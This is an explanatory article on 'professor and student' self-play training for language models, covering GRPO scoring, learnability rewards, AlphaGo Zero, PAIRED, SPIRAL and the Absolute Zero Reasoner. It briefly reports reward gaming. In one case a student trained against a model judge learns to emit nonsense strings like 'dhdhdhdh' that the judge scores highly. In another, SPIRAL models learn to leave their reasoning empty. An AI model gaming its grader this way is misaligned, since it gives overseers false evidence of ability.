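# Professor and Student AI Systems as a Route to Training Beyond Human Data

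## What professor and student training is and why people want it

Professor and student training is a way of improving language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One model, the professor, sets problems, and another, the student, learns by attempting them. As the student improves, the professor has to find harder problems. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led self-driving at Tesla, asked in an October 2025 interview why one language model can't write increasingly hard problems for another to solve. In the interview, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he compared the idea to AlphaGo, the program that became strong at the board game Go by playing against itself. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had described such a system that May, with a single model in both roles, although Karpathy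 said, "No one has done it yet." His other claim, that nothing he had seen did it convincingly, is harder to rebut.

Researchers call the professor a proposer, challenger, conjecturer, generator or teacher, and the student a solver, prover or learner.

### The shortage of text and of problems

A language model starts as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Bigger models need more text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Patel put the training text of Meta's Llama 3 at about 15 trillion tokens. The paper forecast that, if trends continued, developers would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

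The date is uncertain, and the same group had expected in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed the forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated books and papers, which made the usable stock about five times larger, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might pass human level, still cites the 2024 forecast, but treats the shortage as probably "a friction but not a fundamental blocker", because developers may be able to turn computing power into new data. The crude way to do this is to train each model on the previous one's output, which can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. Karpathy shares this worry. According to Zvi's account of the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej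 Karpathy*, Karpathy observed that a model asked ten times for its thoughts on a book chapter will produce much the same thoughts each time.

Developers are short of suitable training problems as well as text. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the later stages of training, which often use synthetic tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computing power as training on general text, or more. Those stages need problems that are hard enough for the current model and have answers that can be checked. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) wrote in *LILO* that developers spend "millions of pounds" on producing new sets of these problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists concerns about privacy, copyright and bias, and finer control over difficulty and coverage, as further reasons to generate data instead of collecting it.

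Another reason people want this training is that humans can set only problems they understand. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that a system more capable than the people setting its problems might have little to learn from them, though they described this as a hypothetical future.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the professor writes this problem: how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? The student attempts it eight times, and the attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Two reach the correct answer, 400. Five reach 466 because they include the numbers divisible by both, and one reaches 532 because it counts those numbers twice.

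In this example, a program of a few lines can mark the eight answers by counting the numbers directly, which gives 400. The training software then adjusts the student to make reasoning like that in the two correct attempts more likely and reasoning like that in the other six less likely. It also scores the professor. Two correct answers out of eight suggest that the problem is difficult for this student but still within reach, so the professor earns a good reward and becomes more likely to write problems of that kind. Both the student and the professor have changed slightly by the time the next turn begins.

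Some systems use two separate models, and others use one model that alternates between the two roles. Some keep the professor fixed for long periods while the student trains.

### How the student learns from its marks

The student usually learns through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning, the older alternative, requires a worked solution to every problem, which the model learns to copy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only the problem and a fixed test of the final answer. The model writes its own reasoning, and the test returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This saves a great deal of expert labour, but the reward carries little information. Karpathy complains, as Zvi reports, that a correct final answer reinforces everything that led to it, including wrong turns.

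The most common rule for converting marks into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It compares the attempts at one problem with each other. In the example, the marks are two 1s and six 0s, so the average is 0.25. GRPO subtracts the average from each mark, which leaves 0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then divides by the standard deviation of the marks, here 0.43, which gives each correct attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These scores, called advantages, determine how strongly training makes each attempt more or less likely.

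This rule gives rare successes a large weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the weight of a correct attempt as the square root of the number of wrong attempts divided by the number of right ones. One success among eight attempts therefore gets a weight of +2.65, while seven successes get +0.38 each. The large weight is useful when the rare success is real, but when it comes from a lucky guess or a marking error, the rule most strongly reinforces an attempt the student should not learn from.

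If all eight attempts are right, the average is 1, every mark equals the average, and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight are wrong. In both cases the student gets no update, and the computing power used for the attempts is wasted. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved a more general statement in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With k correct attempts in a group of G, the update points from the wrong attempts towards the right ones, and its multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G, the standard deviation of the marks. The multiplier is largest when the group splits evenly between right and wrong, and it falls to zero when all the attempts are right or all are wrong.

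| Correct out of 8 | Pass rate p | Score of each correct attempt | Multiplier of the update | p(1 − p) | 1 − p, set to 0 at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unanimous groups are common. If a student solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail about two times in three. Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. More attempts help but take more compute. A problem that the student solves half the time needs 11 attempts to yield 95% of the signal that a very large group would give, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

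The zero comes from comparing attempts within a group, and other scoring rules avoid it. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tests a variant that gives every correct attempt +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. This variant does learn from groups where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. But a group of eight failures can only push the student away from what it tried, because the group contains no successful attempt to move towards.

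### Paying the professor

The pass rate, p, is the fraction of the student's attempts that succeed. A professor rewarded for stumping the student would write impossible problems, and one rewarded for the student's success would write trivial ones. A learnability reward favors problems between these extremes. A common measure is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the student succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always or never succeeds. *LearnAlign* (2025) gives the intuition that p measures how often the student sees a correct solution, 1 − p measures how much room the student has to improve, and a useful problem needs both.

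Foster and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that for several standard training rules the improvement from one update cannot exceed a quantity proportional to p(1 − p). The student therefore cannot learn much from one update on a problem with a very low or very high pass rate, but the bound does not establish how much it will gain from a problem in the middle. The proof does not carry over to GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, although Bay and Yearick's exact formula shows that GRPO's update also shrinks as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1.

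The experiments in *LILO* support the theory on a small scale. At each step the software drew four times as many human-written questions as it needed, let the model attempt each one eight times, and trained on those with the highest p(1 − p). On MATH, a set of 12,000 competition problems, a model of about one billion parameters trained with PPO (an older relative of GRPO) matched its previous best in 2.5 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy rose from 19.1% to 21.8%. Each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so the time needed fell by about half. With GRPO on a larger set, accuracy rose less, from 35.5% to 37.1%.

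Foster and colleagues also found that learnable questions became harder to find as training went on. An improving student runs out of useful problems in a fixed set well before it has nothing left to learn. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) adds a second model, a selector, that predicts which questions the student will get right on some attempts and wrong on others, and gives it those. The selector does part of a professor's job by adapting to the student, but it can only choose among existing questions, while a full professor writes its own.

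The exact form of the reward also affects which problems it favours. Zhao and colleagues give the professor a reward of 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1. As the last column of the table shows, this favours the hardest problem that the student solves at least once, whereas p(1 − p) favours problems that the student solves in half of its attempts.

Neither formula accounts for whether the problem makes sense. An ambiguous question can have a pass rate of 0.5 and earn the full reward if the student reads it one way half the time and another way the other half. A sound question can also earn the full reward if the marking is unreliable, because the reward is calculated from the marks.

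### Where the marks come from

Professor and student systems differ most in how they decide that an answer is right. The most dependable method is to use a checker that is not a language model, such as a program run, a proof assistant (software that verifies each step of a formal proof), or the rules of a game. A persuasive explanation cannot make such a checker accept a wrong answer. However, using a checker restricts the professor to problems that a machine can settle, which suits arithmetic and code but excludes most of history, law and medicine.

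Documents work for more subjects than checkers do. The professor reads a passage that the student cannot see and writes a question that the passage answers. The answer is as reliable as the text, provided the professor has read it correctly. Checkers and documents are both forms of grounding, meaning input to the training loop from outside the models.

Another option is a judge, a language model that grades the answers. A judge can grade an essay or a piece of advice, but it can also make mistakes that a student learns to exploit. According to Zvi's summary, Karpathy told Patel that a student trained for long enough against such a judge finds nonsense strings like "dhdhdhdh" that the judge scores highly, and starts producing them.

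The easiest source of answers is the student itself. The software treats the most frequent answer among the student's attempts as correct. This answer is called a pseudo-label because nothing has confirmed it. In the counting problem above, the most frequent answer is 466, so the five attempts that made the same slip would earn the reward and the two correct ones would count as errors. Majority voting works when the student gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one, which is more likely on easy problems than on the hard ones the professor has reason to write. Voting also hides impossible problems. Some answer always comes first or ties for first, so the measured pass rate never falls to zero, and the learnability reward can no longer be used to identify questions that have no answer.

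Training is a closed loop when the models supply both the problems and the marks, with no grounding. *From AGI to ASI* lists the lack of scalable, trustworthy evaluation as a separate bottleneck from the shortage of data, and warns that self-improvement could stall or degenerate without such evaluation. A professor can relieve the shortage of problems at once, but that does not increase the supply of reliable marks.

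### Distillation and "zero data"

In professor and student training, the student learns from its own attempts at problems the professor sets, and the new information in each turn is the mark the attempt receives. The professor need not be able to solve the problems itself. This differs from distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Distillation is effective and takes little compute, and many small models get much of their ability from it. But it has no obvious use for whoever already has the strongest model because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, there is nothing stronger to imitate.

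The term "zero data" is common in papers on these systems, but its meaning varies. In the wider literature on reasoning models, "zero" training means that the model gets no worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins, although people still write the questions and answers. Zhao and colleagues remove the human-written questions too, but they start with a base model already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code, which is where its ability to write sensible problems comes from. Levine (2026) is the main exception. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, he started both models from random settings and trained neither on natural data.

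Most researchers start from a base model because it gives the student enough early successes to learn by comparing its attempts. Karpathy told Patel about an early OpenAI project to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent began without a language model, pressed keys more or less at random, and hardly ever earned a reward. With a pass rate close to zero on every task, it could not learn.

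### Whether human data is a ceiling

Part of the case for these systems rests on the idea that a model trained on human work can get no further than humans have. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, disputes this. Its main example is Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars but never worked out the law behind its motion, which Johannes Kepler later found using Brahe's records. A model trained to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would predict better the more it understood planetary motion, so training could reward an understanding that Brahe lacked. A learner can also pick up its teachers' methods and apply them faster and with fewer mistakes. AlphaGo learned extensively from human games and then beat the best human players, although AlphaGo Zero, which saw no human games, became even stronger.

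The argument holds in principle, and *If Anyone Builds It* claims no more than that, noting that language models trained on orbital paths have so far failed to apply Newton's mechanics to them. The example also depends on what the journal contains. Brahe's entries recorded observations of Mars, which held information that a better astronomer could find, whereas the answers at the back of a mathematics textbook contain only what the author had already worked out.

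The claim is about how good a learner can become, not whether it will have enough problems to keep learning from. A student that has overtaken its textbooks solves every exercise in them on every attempt, so under GRPO it learns nothing more from them.

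## AlphaGo Zero and agents that set tasks for each other

Karpathy's comparison with AlphaGo best fits AlphaGo Zero, the version that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in October 2017. Earlier versions began by imitating human players, but AlphaGo Zero learned Go only from games against itself. It has no professor, because nothing in the system writes problems. Each board position is a problem for the program, and the positions get harder because the opponent is a copy of the program and improves at the same rate.

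### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program with two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with a forecast of who will win. Its weights start at random values, so its output is useless at first.

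Before each move, the search uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position. At every step, the search favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and also moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning there, and the search uses that estimate to update the value it assigns to every move along the line.

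Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. Simulations show that A loses a group of stones a few moves later, so the search uses 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on B. The search's probability for B is B's share of the simulations, 62.5%. This is a better judgement of B than the network's original 10%, and it becomes the network's training target.

When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the software trains the network on positions from recent games. For each position it adjusts the weights to reduce

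(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log q(a).

Here z is the result for the player about to move (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move a, π(a) is the probability from the search and q(a) is the probability from the network. The first term shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the result. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. A third term, omitted here, discourages very large weights.

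The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games. Because the search starts from better guesses, it finds better moves, which become the next training targets. To guard against steps backwards, Silver and colleagues tested the new network after every 1,000 training steps in 400 games against the best one so far. They used it to generate further training games only if it won more than 55% of the test games.

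### Results against earlier versions

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program had surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

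| Program | Learned from human games? | Hardware when playing | Elo rating | Match against AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | none |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | lost 0–100 to the three-day version |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | lost 11–89 to the 40-day version |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | |

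Elo ratings measure relative playing strength, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. (GPUs and TPUs are chips for running neural networks.)

Master relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board as well as human games, so the match against it doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. For a closer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

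In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program "becomes its own teacher". More exactly, the search teaches the network. Without the search, the fully trained network has a rating of only 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the complete program. So throughout training, the network can imitate something much stronger than itself. By contrast, a student language model trained with GRPO usually learns only from the scores on its own attempts.

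### What came free with the game

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that someone would have to replace to apply the method to another game. The main item is a perfect set of rules, which the program uses to find the legal moves and the exact position each one produces. It can therefore simulate thousands of continuations without error. The rules also determine who has won. The scoring that human players use is not well defined if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled, so the researchers trained the program with a stricter version that always gives a result. The program also uses the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value.

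Self-play also provided the right level of difficulty. A player facing an equal wins about half the time, and the usual learnability reward, p(1 − p), is highest when the pass rate p is one half. Nobody had to design a curriculum or estimate how hard a position was.

DeepMind showed in December 2017 that the method also worked beyond Go. AlphaZero, a more general version, surpassed the strongest existing programs at chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, within 24 hours of training. At Go, it beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. But chess and shogi had the same advantages as Go. Silver and colleagues describe the method as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", where one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see everything. The psychologist Gary Marcus cautioned at the time that the program might contain its designers' implicit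 knowledge of how to build machines for problems like Go.

Most things worth learning are not competitive games, so the next step was to find a way for one agent to give another suitable practice outside a game.

### Alice and Bob

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes training two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice, the professor, acts in a simulated world for a while and then stops. Bob, the student, must either repeat what Alice did, starting from the same place, or undo it. In one experiment, the world is a small maze with a light switch, a door and a key switch that opens the door. Alice might turn on the light and open the door, and Bob must then bring the maze into the same state.

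If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_B = −γ t_B,

where γ is a constant that sets the scale. Bob therefore does best by finishing quickly, and Alice earns something only when Bob takes longer than Alice did. The two share a limit of t_max steps, and if Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps that remained, t_max − t_A.

In the maze, γ was 0.1 and the limit was 80 steps. The rewards for some possible rounds are as follows.

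| Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | fails, counted as 70 | 6.0 | −7.0 |
| 35 | fails, counted as 45 | 1.0 | −4.5 |

When Bob fails, Alice's reward is γ(t_max − 2t_A), which falls as Alice takes more steps. Alice therefore does best by setting the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do. Once Bob learns it, the reward disappears and Alice has to find a slightly harder task.

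A learnability reward is zero for a problem that the student always fails, whereas Alice's reward is highest for tasks that Bob fails. This doesn't lead her to set impossible tasks when Bob has to repeat what she did, because she has just done it. If he has to undo it instead, the task is sure to be possible only if her actions can be reversed. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore limited the method to worlds that the software can reset or in which nearly everything can be undone.

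They also proved that if neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states. The proof covers a simple case in which the world has a finite number of states, actions have predictable results, and Bob can store a separate decision for every combination of current state and goal. If Bob were slow on some route, Alice could earn a reward by setting it, so Alice could still do better.

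In the maze, Alice at first touched nothing, then began setting tasks that involved one object, then two, then three. An Alice that acted at random never got beyond one. Practising on Alice's tasks also helped Bob learn a separate task, reaching a flag behind the door, in far fewer attempts than the agent needed without the practice. In another test, a simulated swimming worm had to collect apples and avoid bombs. Basic reinforcement learning failed completely when trained on this task alone but succeeded when self-play was added, with a final score about the same as that of an existing method that rewards agents for exploring. The comparisons count only attempts at the final task, not the practice rounds, so they show that self-play reduces the need for externally supplied rewards, but not necessarily computing time.

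In the swimming experiment, Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction. Alice is rewarded for finding the task that is hardest for Bob, but not for covering all the tasks he finds hard. The proof does not apply to neural networks that improve by small adjustments. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggested training several Alices and pushing them to behave differently.

### A robot arm with a worked solution for every task

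OpenAI tried the idea on a larger scale. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated robot arm at a table with objects on it. Alice moves the objects for a fixed time, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob has to reach it from the original arrangement. Alice receives 5 points if Bob fails and none if Bob succeeds. Alice also gains 1 point for a valid goal and loses 3 for putting objects outside the permitted area. The simulator measures how far each object is from its target position and angle to determine whether Bob has succeeded.

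The researchers tested Bob on pushing, flipping, picking up and stacking blocks, none of which they had set as training tasks, and found that it had learned all four skills. For comparison, they trained other agents directly on those tasks, using courses of lessons designed by hand. An agent whose course gradually increased the distance the blocks had to move learned only to push and flip a single block. Another, whose course gradually added more lifting and stacking, learned nothing. Even with all the hand-designed courses combined, the agent never learned to pick up or stack. With more computing power and up to ten objects of varied shapes in training, Bob could also set a table and solve some simple puzzles, though it struggled to catch a rolling ball or stack more than three blocks in the right order.

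Whenever Bob failed, the software trained it to imitate the movements Alice had used to create the goal. When the researchers removed this step, Bob failed every test task, because the reward for success was too rare to learn from on its own, much as in Karpathy's story of the agent pressing keys at random.

Alice could provide solutions without being a better robot operator than Bob, because making a problem can be easier than solving it. Alice might knock two blocks into an unusual arrangement by accident, and the record of her actions would still be a solution. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy and produces a hard factoring problem with a known answer.

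### Regret, or the gap between two students

Alice can set only tasks that it can carry out. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted a professor that could design the environment itself, for instance by placing the walls of a maze. This gives the professor more freedom, but it also lets the professor create impossible tasks, such as a maze whose exit is completely walled off.

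Two simpler ways of generating mazes work poorly. Placing walls at random seldom produces anything that looks like a maze, and the difficulty doesn't change as the student improves. Rewarding the professor for the student's failures teaches it to build mazes with no way out.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, adds a second student. Both students attempt the same maze, and the professor's reward is the second student's score minus the first student's. The researchers call this difference regret, a term from decision theory for the gap between what someone achieved and the best they could have achieved. Nobody knows the best possible score for a newly invented maze, so PAIRED uses the second student's score instead. Training rewards the second student for increasing the gap and the first for closing it. Because scores vary a lot between attempts, the researchers had each student try several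 times, then calculated regret from the second student's best score and the first student's average.

Suppose reaching the exit scores 1 and failing scores 0. The regret is 0 in a maze with no way out, where both students score 0, and in an empty room, where both score 1. If the second student gets out at least once and the first gets out in one attempt out of four, the regret is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The professor therefore gains nothing by building impossible mazes, and has to keep finding new mazes as the first student catches up.

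If each attempt scores 0 or 1, regret equals 1 − p whenever the second student succeeds at least once, where p is the first student's pass rate. Zhao and colleagues later used nearly the same formula in *Absolute Zero*. They had only one student, so they treated a single success by that student as evidence that a problem could be solved.

Dennis and colleagues proved that minimising worst-case regret leads to a strategy that succeeds in every solvable maze, provided such a strategy exists and any success scores clearly better than any failure. Choosing the strategy with the best worst-case score does not guarantee this, because an impossible maze gives every strategy the same worst case. In their experiments, students trained with PAIRED could solve difficult hand-designed mazes that students trained by the two simpler methods could not.

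The guarantee is weaker in practice because the second student is also still learning. A maze that is solvable but too hard for both students gives the professor no reward, so regret can exclude useful problems along with impossible ones. The guarantee also depends on correct marking. If a judge accepted a wrong answer from the second student but rejected the same answer from the first, it would create regret where there was nothing to learn.

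### Whether self-play carries over to language

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was once among the strongest supporters of self-play. In a 2017 talk he speculated that agents competing in a society might become steadily more intelligent, as early humans perhaps did. He was more reserved in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said self-play had interested him because it offered a way to create models "using compute only, without data". But he thought that self-play, at least in its older form where agents compete with each other, was "too narrow" and developed only skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He added that the idea was now being used in a different form, in systems where one model looks for mistakes in another's work.

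Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs that beat leading professionals, argues that self-play has worked so well in chess, Go and poker because they are two-player zero-sum games. These games have a strategy, called minimax, that guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. If self-play arrives at that strategy, the guarantee also covers opponents the program has never played. There is no such guarantee when both sides can gain or when there are more than two players. For example, two copies of a model could learn a way of bargaining that works perfectly between them but fails with anyone else.

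The simplest way to make problem-setting zero-sum is to have the professor gain exactly what the student loses, but the professor then sets mazes with no way out. PAIRED avoids such mazes and keeps the two sides opposed, because the professor and the second student try to widen the gap between the two students' scores while the first student tries to close it. It therefore has its own guarantee, provided training settles at a point where neither side can do better. A learnability reward such as p(1 − p), where p is the student's pass rate, is not zero-sum. Both sides gain when the student improves from a pass rate below one half, so Brown's argument does not cover it.

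Sutskever's objection is easier to test, because a researcher can train a language model on games and see whether it improves at anything else.

### Language models that play games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three simple text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a negotiation over resources. One model played both sides. It wrote out its reasoning before every move, and the rules of the game set the reward at +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The model saw no mathematics problems during this training.

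The researchers then tested it on eight sets of questions, mostly competition mathematics with some science and general knowledge. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A model twice the size rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller model to imitate 25,000 games played by a much larger one, which raised its average only to 39.7%. When they examined the written reasoning, they found habits that were useful in both games and mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

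These results count against the strongest version of Sutskever's claim, but they don't show that the models learned mathematics from tic-tac-toe. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller model's score to 43.4%, so one very simple game accounted for most of the gain. A base model has had little practice in reasoning through a question and giving a final answer, so any training that rewards careful reasoning might bring out abilities it already had. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points. But Liu and colleagues report that a model with extensive earlier training in reasoning also improved.

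Self-play can also lead a language model to stop writing out its reasoning, a failure that AlphaGo Zero did not have. In tic-tac-toe, the first player has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence that the model played well. SPIRAL corrects for this by subtracting from the reward a running average of the results for each side of each game. Without this correction, the models began to skip their reasoning after about 200 training steps and eventually left it empty, and their gains outside the games disappeared.

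*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) expanded SPIRAL's small set of games by having language models invent new ones. One model writes the rules of a new game, and another turns them into code. The second model can fill in only certain parts of a fixed template, such as which moves are legal and who has won, and cannot alter the part that hands out the rewards. A model from a different family then writes its own version of the game from the same rules, and the software plays both versions with identical moves. If the outcomes ever differ, the researchers discard the game. This process added 26 games to SPIRAL's three, and changes to rules and board sizes produced hundreds of variants.

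The model first imitated a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which played the games against itself, and then learned from its own self-play. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 | 2.8 |
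| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 0.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 0.3 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. For Qwen3-4B-Base, self-play provided 2.4 of the 19.4 points gained. A developer that already has the strongest model would have to rely on self-play alone. The small gains from self-play also depended on a new way of estimating the model's expected result in each game. When SPIRAL's method was used instead, self-play slightly lowered the scores of the Mistral and GLM models.

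The invented games were nonetheless good training material. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 62.5 after imitating play of the new games, compared with 60.6 for SPIRAL's three games and 60.8 for ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of text from the same larger model each time. Mistral was the exception, scoring 53.7 with ordinary problems and 47.9 with games. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, with the same number of recorded games, raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5, but adding recorded games beyond about 1,000 made little difference.

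The pattern of gains partly supports Sutskever. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation raised logic scores by 28.5 points and mathematics by 13.2, but knowledge by only 6.7. The self-play gains were also concentrated in logic. The skills transfer, but mostly to tasks that resemble the games. More kinds of games could widen the range of tasks that improve. GameSmith's game-writing models only partly fill the professor's role, because their reward does not depend on what the student learns and they do not adjust the games as the student improves.

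### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has made the largest bet that learning from experience will generalise. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs and is valued at $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Press reports in February 2026 put its first funding round at about $1 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls the company an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer and reports that it wants to build "superlearners" that rely on reinforcement learning.

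Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June 2026 to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that in September the company gave six new recruits the title of cofounder, although none of them had founded it. One of the six, Lasse Espeholt, was the lead author of a 2018 design for large-scale reinforcement learning that SPIRAL's training software follows.

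Silver's record is a good reason to take the plan seriously, but AlphaGo Zero's success does not show where a superlearner would get rules and scores outside a game. The company does not appear to have published a trained system or any test results yet.

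## Absolute Zero: invented programs checked by running them

Computer code can supply the rules and scores that most subjects outside games lack, because a program and an input determine an output that anyone can see by running the program. Zhao and colleagues built on this in May 2025 with the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one language model plays both professor and student (called proposer and solver in the paper). The Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, is the checker.

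### One program, three kinds of problem

Each problem comes from a triplet: a program, an input and the resulting output. The system hides one of the three and asks the student to supply it. Take this short program, which adds up the odd numbers in a list:

```
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)
```

Given the input [3, 4, 8, 5], it ignores 4 and 8 and returns 3 + 5 = 8.

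In a deduction problem, the student is given the program and the input and has to predict the output by reasoning through the code. In an abduction problem, it is given the program and the output, 8, and has to find an input that produces it. Both [3, 5] and [7, 1, 2] work, so the checker runs the program on the student's input and accepts it if the result is 8.

In an induction problem, the student must write the program. The professor takes an existing program and writes several inputs for it, ten in the paper's example, and a message describing what the program does. The student sees the message and half of the input and output pairs, such as [7] giving 7 and [2, 6] giving 0. Its program must also give the right outputs for the hidden half, so a program that only lists the visible answers will fail. The message helps because infinitely many programs fit any handful of examples.

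The professor can set a deduction or abduction problem without knowing the answer. It writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. As with the robot arm that knocked blocks into new arrangements, setting the problem can be much easier than solving it.

### The training loop

The loop starts from a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say the base model could start without it. Before any training, the base model writes an initial 256 triplets, which the software stores.

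Each training step begins with the professor. For deduction and abduction, the software picks six past triplets at random and prompts the model for a program and input that differ from them. For induction, it picks one stored program and prompts the model for the inputs and the message.

The software then filters the proposals. It runs each program and rejects any that crash or return nothing. It also rejects programs that use certain ready-made modules, including those for random numbers, the time of day and cryptographic scrambling. Finally, it runs each remaining program again and rejects any whose output changes. Every triplet that passes goes into the store, even if it earns the professor no reward. If too few pass, the software fills the gap with older problems from the store.

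Next, the student attempts 64 problems of each kind. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a reply in the wrong format −1. The software also estimates the pass rate p of each new problem from eight attempts.

The last stage updates the model on its work in both roles. The three kinds of problem and two roles make six groups, and the software compares each reply's reward with the average for its group. If half the deduction attempts are right and the rest wrong, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.75, so each correct attempt gets a score of +1 and each wrong one −1. Unlike GRPO, this rule lets the model learn from problems that the student always solves or always fails.

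### What the professor earns

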